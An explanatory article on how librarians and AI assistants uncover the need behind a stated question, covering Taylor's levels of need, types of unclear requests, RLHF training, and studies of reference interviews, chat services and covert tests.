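# Eliciting the need behind a query before answering it

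## The stated question and the need behind it

Eliciting the need behind a query means finding out what a person needs to know and why before answering the question they asked. Reference librarians have worked at this for decades, and AI assistants now have the same task. In one American case from the 1960s, a request for a librarian to verify that a certain place existed turned into a search for information on rat repellents.

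The case comes from Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), which mentions it in half a line alongside two others. In one, a request for a directory address developed into a search on molds. In the other, a request for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. The wording of all these requests was fine, but a librarian could have met each one exactly as asked, by confirming that the place existed or handing over the magazine, and the person would have left without what they came for.

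The stated question is what a person first asks a librarian or a system. The information need is what the person has to find out to do or settle what they have in mind, whether or not they can say it. Librarians call the conversation that leads from the question to the need the reference interview. Taylor called it negotiation.

### Four levels of need

Taylor explained the gap by describing how a question forms. It starts as a visceral need, a lack of information that the person may not be aware of and probably cannot put into words. They may feel only a vague dissatisfaction. It becomes a conscious need when the person can describe an ill-defined area of indecision to themselves, though the description would ramble if they spoke it aloud. The next stage is a formalized need, a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. The last is a compromised need, in which the person rewords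 that statement to fit what they think the library can provide, such as a book, a report or a table.

Taylor does not say how the conversation got from the place name to the rats, but an invented example can illustrate the levels. An employee of a grain company is uneasy about the stock figures (visceral). The employee then suspects rats and wonders what other companies do about them (conscious). Next, the employee forms a specific question about which substances keep rats away from stored grain (formalized). Finally, the employee remembers hearing of a trial in some town and, knowing that libraries have atlases, asks the librarian whether the town exists (compromised).

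Taylor offered the levels only as convenient points along a continuum. The librarian receives the compromised version. A skilled librarian works back with the person to the formalized need, possibly even to the conscious one, and then forward to a search that suits the collection.

People compromise their questions partly because they are guessing at how the library works. Taylor thought they also do it out of something like shame, asking very specific questions to hide their ignorance. How they ask also depends on whom they think they are talking to. People will ramble to a colleague but give tidy instructions to a system, and one librarian remarked, "For most people, I am the information system." If the person accepts the librarian as a colleague, which usually requires the librarian to know something about the subject, the negotiation can begin at an earlier level.

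Taylor generalised this into a distinction between commands and questions. In a command, a person asks for a specific item, having already assumed it will do. The library delivers it, the process ends, and the person is satisfied "by definition". A question describes an area of doubt and can change during the search. At Lehigh University, where Taylor did the work, about twenty undergraduates kept accounts of searches they chose themselves. One wanted to know how the differential amplifier in a particular Philco memory unit worked, ran out of material on that unit, and ended by asking how to analyse transistor differential amplifiers in general. That student had no fixed need to uncover, because the search changed what would count as an answer.

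### What librarians try to find out

The librarians Taylor interviewed sought five kinds of information from the people they helped. Taylor called these kinds filters and listed them roughly in the order they come up, though one remark from the user may give information for several at once.

Librarians begin by establishing the subject. One recalled an engineer who wanted material on "contact terminals", a vague term for a kind of electrical connection. The librarian suggested spring terminals, like those in plugs and jacks, and then soldered ones. The engineer rejected both and explained that he meant the wrapped type. A librarian may also interrupt the conversation to make a brief search, then bring back a sample and ask whether it is close to what the person wants.

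Motive is closely tied to subject, and Taylor judged it probably the most critical of the five. People who cannot define what they want can often say why they want it, and the reason may change the whole inquiry. A librarian quoted in Taylor's longer technical report, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), said that users who explain their purpose often clarify the need in their own minds and then reword the request themselves. Asking for the reason takes tact, however. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, observe that asking for reasons can often clarify a need, but that librarians are often advised to avoid a bare "Why do you want this information?"

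The person's background also matters, including their position, what they already know, and whether they have used the library before. It is awkward when the person is asking on someone else's behalf. For example, a vice president may send a competent researcher who does not know what the information is for. The librarian must then find a way to bring the vice president into the conversation without making the researcher look foolish.

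The remaining filters concern the library and the answer. The librarian has to fit the inquiry to the files, which for Taylor include the catalogue, old requests, and the librarian's memory of who in the organisation knows what. One interviewee compared the negotiation to chess, and Taylor added that only the librarian knows the rules. People also arrive with some picture of the answer's form and size. If they need it in thirty minutes, that deadline largely determines what they will accept and what the librarian has time to ask. Someone asking outside their field probably wants a review article, while a specialist might want a full search.

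### What the scheme rests on

Taylor's evidence for the filters came from taped interviews of sixty to ninety minutes with special librarians, who serve a single organisation or field. The acknowledgements in the 1967 report list ten people by name, at employers such as the RAND Corporation and Bell Laboratories, and an eleventh who gave advice by letter and telephone, so the sample was presumably about that size. Taylor chose special librarians because their users bring substantive questions and because these librarians cannot find the material without understanding the request. The choice is sensible for studying negotiation, but it makes the interviews poor evidence of how much negotiation an ordinary library desk requires.

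The interviews also recorded librarians' memories of their exchanges with users, not the exchanges themselves. The word "probably" appears often in the account of the contact terminals. Taylor acknowledged the limits, writing in the article that "Quantitative data about this process is non-existent" and in the report that such a general study probably could not produce any.

The four levels have even less to do with the interviews. In *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, a critical review of the article, Pikas (2007) points out that they come from Taylor's earlier work, which credits them in part to another author. They already appear in Taylor's *The process of asking questions* (1962). They are a plausible model of how questions form, but the interviews did not test it. Yet later writers have cited the article most often for the levels. Tyckoson (2015), introducing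 a reprint of *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, reports an analysis in which 32% of the citations concerned the levels and 21% the negotiation.

Taylor also called it an "obvious truism" that people seldom ask at first for what they want, but this is not obvious. In *Compromised need and the label effect*, Nicolaisen (2009) compared such claims with the available studies and concluded that nobody had shown whether the phenomenon is frequent. Finding out how often requests are defective requires recordings of actual conversations.

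### Ambiguous, underspecified and misstated requests

A request can fail to convey a need in several ways, and the remedy differs with the failure.

An ambiguous request contains words with two or more distinct meanings. A reader who asks for a book on molds may want the fungi or the hollow forms for casting metal, and Taylor's line about the directory address doesn't show which. An underspecified request has a clear meaning but omits a detail that the right answer depends on. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" Without the city, the question is still plainly about the weather, but no one can look up the answer.

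*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, where it is unclear which problem the person means to pose, from underspecified ones, where the problem is clear but the facts of the case are missing. *LHAW* (2026) adds that each reading of an ambiguous request leads to an answer that may be complete, whereas an underspecified request cannot be solved until someone supplies the missing information.

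The distinction between ambiguity and underspecification matters in practice because anyone who knows both meanings of an ambiguous word can notice the ambiguity from the wording, but an omission is harder to notice because users can rarely tell what the other party doesn't know. Studies also use the terms differently. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies ambiguous words as underspecification, so results reported under the same label may concern different things.

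A misstated request asks for the wrong thing because of a false belief or a poor choice of means. Programmers call a common form of this the XY problem. A person wants to do X, does not know how, decides that Y would achieve it, gets stuck on Y, and asks for help with Y. In a conversation reproduced on xyproblem.info, a user asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper supplies the command, then wonders why anyone would want three characters and asks whether the user is after the file extension, the ending that marks a file's type. The user confirms this. Because extensions vary in length, the first command would return "jpg" for "photo.jpg" but "peg" for "photo.jpeg", so the helper gives a different command that takes whatever follows the last dot.

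The first command did exactly what the user had asked for. It would also have worked on many files, so the user might not have discovered the mistake until much later. Misstated requests are troublesome because their wording is neither vague nor incomplete. In *Right answers to wrong questions*, Kilian (2025) notes that research on information seeking has mostly dealt with unclear requests, and argues that users' requests can be an unreliable and even counterproductive basis for helping them with a task. Taylor's place-name request seems to be another misstated request, since its wording was clear but a correct reply would have been useless.

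All of this assumes that the person has a settled intention, which is not always true. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into "the Henderson account" before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed but cannot say what was. Over two more exchanges, the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. The manager could not have worded the first request better, because there was not yet a definite message to convey. In Taylor's terms, the need had not gone beyond the conscious level. Asking such a person what they mean may achieve little. Giving them a draft or a sample to react to may achieve more, and the librarians used their brief preliminary searches in this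 way.

### Three ways to reply

When it is unclear what a request is meant to get, the recipient has three basic options: answer it at face value, ask a question first, or answer under a stated assumption. If someone types "What is the weather?", a system can give the forecast for whatever location it has, ask which city the person means, or say that it is assuming Pittsburgh and give the forecast for there. Stating the assumption lets the user correct it. When a request is misstated, the assumption is about its purpose, as in "if you are after the extension, use this command instead".

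*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write up what they find, into nearly the same categories, which it labels Unaware, Assume and Ask. The label "Unaware" is slightly too strong, because it covers any answer that does not explicitly acknowledge the gap. A system might notice the gap, choose the most likely reading and not mention it, which looks the same to the user as not noticing.

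A clarifying question is one that someone asks the user, before or while answering, to establish what they want. It can be open, letting users reply in their own words, or closed, offering yes or no or a fixed choice. The helper in the filename conversation used both, asking what the user really wanted and then whether it was the extension. Closed questions are quick to answer but generally depend on a good guess, though even a bad guess can help. The librarian's two suggestions about the terminals were wrong, but in rejecting them the engineer supplied the word that mattered.

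The replies can also be combined in sequence, as when the helper answered literally and then asked a question. The choice depends on how much a question would help and how much it would burden the person answering it.

### How an assistant learns to reply

In 1968, Taylor thought it impossible for a machine to duplicate the whole negotiation, but he saw some use in having one ask about purpose. A program like ELIZA, which had held typed conversations with people two years earlier, might ask, "What do you intend to do with this information?" The reply could supply extra search terms, and writing it might make users analyse their own request, even if the program could do little with the answer. Present-day assistants can do a great deal with such an answer, but whether they ask for it depends partly on their training.

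An assistant begins as a language model trained to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further, and the classic recipe is as follows.

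They start with imitation. The model sees many examples of questions with good answers, and learns to predict the answers token by token. This teaches it to respond in the manner of an assistant. Next, people compare replies. They see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these judgements to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model which they have altered so that it gives any reply a single number, its score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the chance that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

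P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as closely as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The assistant writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely. Repeating this over many prompts is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike imitation, which shows the model what to write next, RLHF uses a score for the whole reply, and a clarifying question is scored in the same way as an answer.

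The score is only a stand-in for what people want, as Lambert stresses, and a model can learn to raise it without becoming more useful. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. A program can't easily check whether a response meets an unstated need, because that need appears nowhere in the request.

Researchers avoid this difficulty by using simulated users, whose needs are known because someone wrote them down beforehand. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) defines user simulation as building an agent that mimics how a user interacts with a system, and lists its uses in testing and training. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, and takes up no real person's time. Researchers commonly give a language model a goal hidden from the assistant and instruct it to answer the assistant's questions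 as a person with that goal would. For instance, a researcher could tell the model that it wants file extensions and have it start by asking for the last three characters. If the assistant asks what the characters are for, the simulated user tells it, and the researcher can then check whether the final command handles "photo.jpeg".

Language models trained as assistants do not necessarily make natural users, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained specifically for the user's part. Simulation with a fixed goal has another limit. The simulated user starts with something like Taylor's formalized need, complete and ready to state as soon as the assistant asks, whereas the manager with the Henderson account had no such goal.

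## What recordings of library conversations show

Estimates of how often people ask a librarian for something other than what they need range from about 1 percent to more than 60 percent. The estimates come from different kinds of library and do not all measure the same thing. Some are based on tape recordings, and others only on forms that librarians filled in, which leave out any misunderstanding the librarian did not notice.

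### How often the first question misses the need

Cole's *Some Characteristics of Reference Work* (1946) gives the earliest count of readers who did not ask in specific terms for the material they needed. In April 1941, librarians at thirteen American libraries, eleven of them around Chicago, filled in forms giving what each person had asked for, the exact question, and the books that answered it. Some questions from one day at the St. Louis Public Library brought the total to 1,026 questions. In academic libraries, 45 readers, or nearly 21 percent, had not asked in specific terms, compared with nearly 11 percent in special libraries and 5 out of 467 readers in public libraries.

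Part of the difference is probably real. Students often asked for material on a large subject when they wanted one aspect of it, and academic libraries have more students. More than half of the questions asked for facts, such as which cities have daylight saving time, and people who ask such questions seldom want something else. Even so, 1 percent is hard to believe. If someone asked for a book on furnaces, took it and left, the librarian would record that they wanted a book on furnaces, whatever they had in mind. The librarians also left some questions off the forms because they were too busy, and a busy librarian has little time to find out that a reader wants something else.

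*The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview* (Halldorsson and Murfin, 1977) gives a slightly higher figure for academic libraries. It cites an observational study, Murfin's 1970 master's thesis, in which 25 percent of all questions were "indirect" in some respect. The 1977 article describes an indirect question as one where a person with a specific need asks instead for books on a general subject, or for a type of source that they think will contain the answer. For example, someone who wants a quotation from Aristotle asks where the philosophy books are, and someone who wants material on life-styles as they relate to architecture asks for an index to philosophy. According to the thesis, staff resolved 73 percent of the indirect questions, so the person's need presumably went unmet in about 7 percent of all questions.

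Later writers often refer to Mary Jo Lynch, who studied reference interviews in public libraries for her 1977 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. *Oranges and peaches* (Dewdney and Michell, 1996) cites Lynch's recordings and Dewdney's 1986 thesis for the figure that about half of opening questions require a reference interview. Unlike Cole's figure, this one measures how often there is something to clarify. It does not show how often the first question was a poor guide to the need, because a librarian may need to ask which edition of a book someone wants, or how soon they want it, and then find that the person had asked for exactly the right thing.

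### People searching alone and people talking to a librarian

*User revealment* (Nordlie, 1999) reports the highest estimate. It is also the most informative of these studies because it compares people who searched a library catalogue alone with people who asked a librarian.

The catalogue searches took place at the main public library in Oslo. For four weeks, a program on one of the five public terminals logged everything users typed and everything the catalogue returned, capturing 173 sessions with 351 searches. The conversations took place in a medium-sized Norwegian public library serving about 50,000 people. Over five days, six librarians carried tape recorders, even on their walks to the shelves, and recorded 170 interactions. Half of these concerned a topic rather than, say, a particular book. Nordlie transcribed and analysed 50 of the topical conversations, choosing ones that included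 more than the opening question and a final discussion of the items found.

In at least 60 percent of the 50 conversations, the opening question was less specific than the need that emerged. One woman asked whether the library had any material on things that happened in 1895. The librarian started looking for general books on nineteenth-century history, then learned that the woman's family was about to celebrate a great-grandmother's hundredth birthday and that she wanted a few short items about the year of her birth to enliven a speech. The woman left with photocopies of the local newspaper from 1895. In another conversation, a man asked for a book on dragon ships and stave churches, the medieval wooden churches of Norway. He wanted pictures of the carved figure at the front of such a ship for an upcoming dragon boat festival.

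People at the terminal also began too broadly. Nordlie looked at 137 searches on a topic and compared the first term in each with the rest of the search. Half of the first terms looked suitable because they were about as general as the catalogue's subject headings, but nearly 60 percent of these were too general for what the user seemed to want. Overall, only about a quarter of the searches began with a term as specific as the user's interest. One person typed "Britain", received 545 references, and then tried "Witan", the name of a council of nobles before the Norman Conquest. From this and the terms that followed, Nordlie concluded that the person was interested in medieval British government. Nobody interviewed the users afterwards, so Nordlie had to infer their needs from the logs. But in most cases an outsider could tell from the whole sequence what the person was looking for, though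 no single term expressed it.

About 45 percent of the topical searches in the catalogue failed, compared with under 10 percent of the conversations. This somewhat overstates the librarians' success, because Nordlie counted a conversation as successful if the person left with at least one document and expressed some satisfaction. The woman with the birthday speech would have counted as a success if she had accepted a general history of the nineteenth century and said thank you. The two groups were also different people in different libraries, although Nordlie found their questions similar in subject and complexity. Still, the gap is wide, and one reason may be that the catalogue didn't help people narrow their searches. In the logs, people most often gave up when it returned too many references.

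### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between Nordlie's 60 percent and the 21 and 25 percent from academic libraries comes from the choice of conversations. Nordlie's figure is based on 50 of the 170 recorded interactions, and 60 percent of 50 is 30. If none of the other 120 concealed a narrower need, then 30 out of 170, or 18 percent, began with a question that was too general. Counting only the 85 interactions about a topic would give 35 percent.

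These recalculated figures are low estimates, because people who exchange only a question and an answer have no chance to reveal anything further. They show that 60 percent for conversations with some discussion is compatible with about 20 percent for all exchanges at a desk. Cole's 1 percent for public libraries remains the exception, most likely because of the use of forms.

The definitions differ too. Cole counted people who did not ask in specific terms for the material they needed, including those who named the wrong publication or too broad a subject. Murfin's "indirect" questions, at least as the 1977 article defines them, also include requests for the wrong type of source. Nordlie measured how specific the opening question was, and Lynch's figure covers anything that called for an interview. So "25 percent" in one paper and "60 percent" in another are not measurements of the same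 rate.

However, these studies mostly describe questions that were too general, and few that were wrong. The woman who asked about 1895 did want to know about 1895, but her request was underspecified. A librarian who took it literally would at least have started with the right subject, and the woman could have seen for herself that a thick history book was not much use for a speech.

In Cole's example of the more troublesome kind, a student asked for reports of the Bureau of Standards, an American government laboratory, but wanted to know how to measure the composition of samples that were partly wool. The librarian found the answer through *Chemical Abstracts*, an index to the chemical literature. The request was misstated because the student wrongly believed the reports contained the answer. Murfin's thesis suggests that such mistakes are common among people who ask for a type of source,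 since 64 percent of the sources they chose could be considered inappropriate.

Recordings probably understate how many requests are misstated. If a librarian hands over the reports and the student leaves, the exchange sounds polite and successful on tape, even if the student needed something else. Halldorsson and Murfin similarly wrote that reference staff may be unaware of the extent of communication problems because they get so little feedback.

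Requests can also go wrong because they are ambiguous. Dewdney and Michell describe a user who asked for "Blue Jays" and got books on birds instead of material on the baseball team. Another asked for statistics on whales, which a listener could hear as "Wales", and prevented the confusion by adding that they wanted to know how many whales there are. The examples come from several hundred records of interviews that went wrong, most of them librarians' own accounts. Dewdney and Michell collected as many types of accident as they could and did not estimate how often each occurs.

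### Why people begin with a broad question

One explanation is that people do not yet know what they need. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks proposed in 1982 that a search for information starts from an "anomalous state of knowledge". A person recognises a gap in what they know about a problem but, because of that gap, cannot specify what would fill it. On this view, the broad question is the best the person can manage, much as Taylor supposed of the earlier levels of need.

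Another explanation, also from Taylor, is that people guess what the system can handle. Library catalogues describe whole books under fairly broad headings. Someone who knows this, perhaps from failed searches, may replace a precise question with a general term before typing it. The Danish researcher Ingwersen called the result the "label effect". People reduce their need to a label of one or a few concepts and leave out the context that gives the label its meaning. They may do the same with a librarian, using the language they expect a librarian to use.

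People may also hold back for social reasons. Asking a stranger for a book about 1895 is less personal than telling them about a great-grandmother's birthday party. Conversation researchers have observed that strangers disclose more about themselves as they get to know each other, and a broad opening question may serve mainly to make contact. Patients tell doctors far more intimate things within minutes, but Nordlie suggests that a library user may know more about the subject than the librarian, so the two talk more like strangers than like an expert and a client. Lynch also pointed out that other professionals usually see clients one at a time in a private or semi-private place, while reference librarians wait in public for whoever comes along.

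Nordlie's evidence is strongest against the idea that users cannot describe their need. People asking on their own behalf needed little prompting to give a fuller and more personal version of the problem. The woman with the speech, for example, knew about the birthday from the beginning. Nordlie therefore favoured explaining incomplete first questions by users' guesses about the system and the conventions of conversation.

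The inference is convincing for the birthday but less so for the whole sample. Some users changed their request after the librarian showed them material, and they may have only then worked out what they wanted. In the transcript, this looks much like revealing a need they had all along but hadn't mentioned.

Reluctance to disclose cannot be the full explanation either, because the people at the terminal also began too broadly even though they had nobody to be shy of. Ingwersen also found the label effect in people who thought aloud while searching without a librarian. These findings fit the guess about the system somewhat better, but they would also fit a person who had not yet thought beyond a label. The explanations are compatible, and the same one need not hold for everybody.

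### Questions asked for someone else

Melissa Gross, who introduced the idea of the imposed query in 1995, pointed out that the person at the desk is often not the one with the need. In an imposed query, someone else has set the question, usually a teacher, parent, colleague, supervisor or friend. Gross contrasts this with a self-generated query, where users identify the need themselves. In a study by Saxton and Richardson (2002), 25 percent of adult public library users said they were looking for information for someone else.

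Gross argued that the usual interview techniques do not transfer to imposed queries, which a user asks on someone else's behalf, because the person who knows the need is absent. The librarian can only aim for an answer that is probably right, and cannot rely on the user's reaction to confirm it. Gross therefore held that the librarian should first find out whether the question is imposed or the user's own.

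Nordlie's recordings contain a few inquiries made on behalf of someone else. Unlike the other users, these people gave a much more complete description at the outset but could not then clarify it. They might have described the need so fully because they had nothing personal to hide, or because they had already negotiated the question with the person who sent them.

A query can also become garbled when one person passes it to another. The title of Dewdney and Michell's article comes from a story about a student who demanded a book called "Oranges and Peaches". The librarian asked for the author, and the student found a note that said only "Charles somebody". The student then remarked angrily that the professor had called the book the "Bible of evolution", which led the librarian to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The story circulated in several versions on librarians' newsgroups, so it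 may have been embellished, but it is quite plausible as an account of an imposed query. Direct questions about the title and author produced almost nothing useful, and the librarian identified the book from something the student had overheard and happened to repeat.

### Whether the librarian's questions made the difference

Textbooks on the reference interview commonly advise librarians to ask open questions, particularly about why the person wants the information. Dewdney and Michell defend asking for reasons in their article on "why" questions. Nordlie's recordings of library conversations provided little support for this advice.

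The librarians asked between zero and 13 questions per conversation, averaging 2.4, and 85 percent of the questions were closed. Using open or closed questions made no perceivable difference to the result, and the number of questions was unrelated to the length of the conversation. Users changed their request unprompted as often as they did in reply to a question.

Users also volunteered information that librarians seldom asked for. Of the librarians' requests for information, 48 percent concerned the stated topic, 23 percent concerned matters such as language, urgency or the amount of material, and only 6 percent concerned the user's purpose. Yet purpose made up 30 percent of what users volunteered, and learning it led to most changes in the direction of the search. The librarian who asked the fewest questions had the longest and fullest conversations. By the end, that librarian's users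 had described their needs in at least as much detail, and were at least as satisfied, as the users of the librarian who asked the most. Nordlie attributed this to the librarian's involvement in the user's situation and readiness to discuss the problem.

In a conversation of about five minutes, the librarian and user initially spent about 15 seconds stating and clarifying the problem. After a short look at the catalogue, they went to the shelves together and spent about three quarters of the conversation there. Much of the clarification therefore happened while the librarian was already helping. A user who sees three books on the wrong aspect of a subject can say what is wrong with them, and may mention in passing why they want the information.

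This seriously challenges the idea that a good interview consists of good questions, but the study is too small to settle the matter. Fifty conversations with an average of 2.4 questions contain about 120 questions. If the percentages apply to those, only about 18 questions were open and about seven asked about purpose, far too few to show whether asking about purpose works. Over 90 percent of the conversations succeeded, so better questions could have prevented very few failures. Librarians may also have asked more questions when a request was difficult, which would make useful questions look less effective than they were.

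The recordings clearly show the value of knowing the purpose of a query, however it is learned. Nordlie suggested that catalogues could give users similar openings by pointing out the different aspects of a topic among the results, displaying a few questions drawn from the catalogue's subject headings, or suggesting how to narrow a search that returned more than 100 records. Nordlie did not test these proposals.

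When librarians search on someone's behalf, the person may not be there to correct the search as it goes along, so it makes sense to check more in advance. White's *Questions in Reference Interviews* examined 610 questions from interviews held before such searches of bibliographic databases. About half were verification questions, which check whether something is so, and the information specialist dominated the conversation. Clients asked about the search strategy and the form of the output as well as the subject. The study describes what people asked but does not show which questions improved the searches.

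### Clarification in chat

Online chat services record every conversation in writing, so researchers can study many more of them. One of the first large studies of these records began with *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford, 2007), a conference paper from a project on such services. The full results appeared under the same title in 2011. Radford and four colleagues drew a random sample of 850 transcripts from 651,687 sessions on QuestionPoint, a 24-hour service shared by more than a thousand libraries. The sessions took place between July 2004 and October 2006.

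The researchers set aside 258 transcripts that gave no opportunity for clarification, for instance because the connection failed or nobody asked a question. Librarians sought clarification in 74 percent of the remaining 592 transcripts, or 51 percent of all 850. They asked most often about the topic and second most often about the user's background, such as location or school grade.

Librarians asked 854 questions, a third of them open. The coders sometimes found it difficult to tell open questions from closed ones. "Can you tell me more about what you are looking for?" invites a long reply, but they classed it as closed because a user could answer yes. The same problem affects any study that uses grammar to separate open questions from closed ones.

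Users offered clarification without prompting in 23 percent of the 592 conversations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher one in Nordlie's study, because Radford's team counted conversations and Nordlie compared the sources of changes to a request. The timing was similar in the two studies. More than half of the librarians' clarification came before the search, while users mostly offered theirs during it, sometimes because they saw that the librarian was on the wrong track.

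In one chat, a user asked whether a 15-year-old could start diving classes. Several minutes later the librarian, a scuba diver, reported the minimum ages for scuba courses. The user had meant driving classes but left out a letter, and later grew impatient and logged off. The researchers note that a quick question about what kind of diving would have exposed the error. Many librarians might not have thought to ask it, since the user's sentence made sense as written.

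The study measured accuracy on 134 usable questions, each with a factual answer that anyone could verify quickly, usually in one authoritative source. Librarians answered 98 of them correctly. Of those 98, they had clarified 72 (73 percent), another 21 (21 percent) had received no clarification, and five had needed none. The researchers report the 73 and 21 percent as an increase in accuracy with clarification, but each figure is the group's share of the correct answers, not its accuracy rate.

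Librarians correctly answered 72 of the 96 questions they clarified (75 percent) and 26 of the 38 they didn't (68 percent), a difference of about seven percentage points. If they had answered 75 percent of the unclarified questions correctly, they would have got two or three more right.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian clarified the question | 72 | 24 | 75% |
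| Librarian did not clarify it | 26 | 12 | 68% |

The figure of 73 percent is high mainly because librarians clarified 96 of the 134 questions, or 72 percent. If clarification had made no difference, about 72 percent of the correct answers would still have come from clarified questions. Leaving out the five questions that needed no clarification lowers accuracy on the unclarified questions to 64 percent and widens the gap between the two groups from seven points to 11. With numbers this small, chance could easily account for either gap. For the seven-point gap, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points in favour of not clarifying to about 24 in favour of clarifying.

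Librarians decided for themselves when to clarify, so even a larger sample would not prove that clarification caused the improvement. Careful librarians may both ask more questions and check more sources, and the checking might be what produces the right answer, which would make clarification look more useful than it is. Librarians may also clarify the more confusing questions, which are harder to answer correctly, and this would hide a benefit. Only an experiment that varied whether librarians asked could separate these possibilities. Factual questions like these are also unlikely to show the largest benefit, since a librarian can often look up a date or an address without knowing why the person wants it.

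### Whether users mind

Librarians have worried that people using chat are in too much of a hurry to put up with an interview. Van Duinkerken, Stephens and MacDonald (2009) reviewed 1,435 chats at Texas A&M University and found that 805 users had indicated they were in a hurry. But haste does not seem to make people openly hostile to questions. Marsteller and Mizzy (2003) examined 270 chat transcripts and found only five in which a user reacted negatively to a librarian's clarifying questions.

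Five out of 270 is less than 2 percent, which suggests that a single question rarely annoys users. But the figure covers only reactions that show up in the text. Some people will answer a question they find pointless without complaining, and others will simply leave, which chat users also do for many other reasons. The librarians also chose when to ask, presumably when a question seemed sensible, so users might be less tolerant of a system that questioned everybody.

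### What people ask at a desk today

More recent observations of library desks suggest that most visitors want something simple. In *Is the reference desk used for reference interviews*, Bøyum, Byström and Pharo (2021) observed conversations at the desk of one university library. Most inquiries concerned the library's collections and procedures and seemed easy to answer, and much of the work was lending out desk supplies. Librarians used interview techniques in only 5 percent of the recorded inquiries. *May I Borrow a Stapler?* reports a four-week count of questions at another university library with several branches. Of these questions, 8 percent required counselling and guidance, 16 percent concerned practical matters such as opening hours and lost property, and 8 percent concerned information technology.

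Larger collections of desk records, several of which McAdoo (2022) reviews in *What Do Reference Librarians Do Now?*, support this. Ryan (2008) judged that people without a librarian's training could probably have answered 89 percent of nearly 7,000 inquiries. Lenkart and Yu (2017) classed just under 9 percent of more than 66,000 inquiries as research assistance or quick factual questions. The accuracy of such records depends on desk staff choosing the right category. At McAdoo's university, staff recorded printing problems under seven of the nine available query types.

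Reference inquiries also fell by 50 percent between 1994 and 2008, according to an American Library Association study cited by McAdoo, who attributes part of the decline to people's ability to search for themselves. Cole's students in 1941 had to ask someone or use the card catalogue, whereas students now can type a broad question into a search engine without appearing in a library's records. A fall in the share of desk questions that are difficult therefore does not mean that people have fewer difficult questions.

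These studies suggest that not every request hides another. Somebody who asks to borrow a stapler almost certainly wants to staple something, and would find it tiresome to explain what. But the 5 percent in Bøyum and colleagues' study is only how often librarians probed, so the other 95 percent could include needs that nobody looked for. Even an easy question can conceal another, as Taylor's place-name request did.

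## What covert tests of librarians show

In a covert test, the researcher knows the need before the conversation starts. A tester poses as an ordinary library user, asks a member of staff a prepared question, and reveals the underlying need only if asked. The staff do not know the user is a tester, though their managers may. If a tester who wants a quotation leaves with directions to the philosophy shelves, the need went unmet, even if the exchange sounded friendly.

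Library researchers call covert testing of librarians unobtrusive testing. Terence Crowley first applied it to reference service in 1967. Thomas Childers drew on more than sixty studies from the following two decades in a chapter of Allen's *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel* (1991). Secrecy matters because people do better when they know someone is watching. Weech and Goldhor (1982) put identical questions to a group of Illinois public libraries both openly and covertly. Staff answered 70 percent correctly when unaware of the test, and about 15 percent more when they knew.

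Asking users whether they were satisfied is no substitute for checking whether the answers were correct. In one covert study that Childers cites, the library answered correctly 75 percent of the time, yet the testers were satisfied 90 percent of the time and willing to recommend the library 97 percent of the time.

Most covert tests measure whether a librarian can find a correct fact. Far fewer examine whether the librarian finds out what the person wants.

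### Indirect questions and faulty information

Halldorsson and Murfin, whose 1977 article supplied some of the earlier estimates of how often requests mislead, designed an experiment around such requests. Seven investigators took 25 pairs of questions to two medium-sized university libraries in the American Midwest. In one, people without library degrees staffed the information desk and could call on subject specialists. In the other, professional librarians staffed the desk at all times.

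Each pair opened with an indirect question, such as "Where are your literature books?", from someone with a specific need. The investigators acted slightly lost and made remarks like "I'm new here" to alert the staff. It counted as a success if the staff member asked for anything more specific within five minutes.

The investigator then gave the same staff member a specific request with a mistake in it. One request was for the poem "Agnes Eve" by Shelley, which is really "The Eve of St. Agnes" by Keats. Another was for the author Massaponti, meaning Maupassant. The staff member had to notice the error and either correct it or show the investigator where to find the correct information. The conversation had no time limit, but if the staff member tried to end it within fifteen minutes, the investigator mildly resisted the first attempt.

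| Type of question | Times asked at each library | Successes, nonprofessional staff | Successes, professional librarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect: books on a broad subject | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Indirect: wrong type of source | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Faulty: misspelled name | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Faulty: other wrong information | 13 | 2 | 5 |

The counts are more reliable than the printed percentages, though they are also slightly inconsistent. The table accounts for only 21 of the 25 indirect questions. It lists 14 successes on faulty information for the professionals, but elsewhere the article gives 13 without a colleague's help and 15 with it. The article prints the 15 as 67 percent, but 15 out of 25 is 60 percent. Nonprofessionals had five successes without help and seven (28 percent) with it. These errors do not change which group did better.

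The professionals succeeded on 19 of 21 indirect questions, but success meant only that they probed. Nobody scored whether the user then got what they wanted. When asked for an almanac to literature, a professional tended to reply almost automatically, "What type of thing do you want to look up?" Nonprofessionals more often took the user to the catalogue and looked under "literature – almanacs". They seemed to see their job as teaching people to use the library, and they taught people to use whatever they had asked for.

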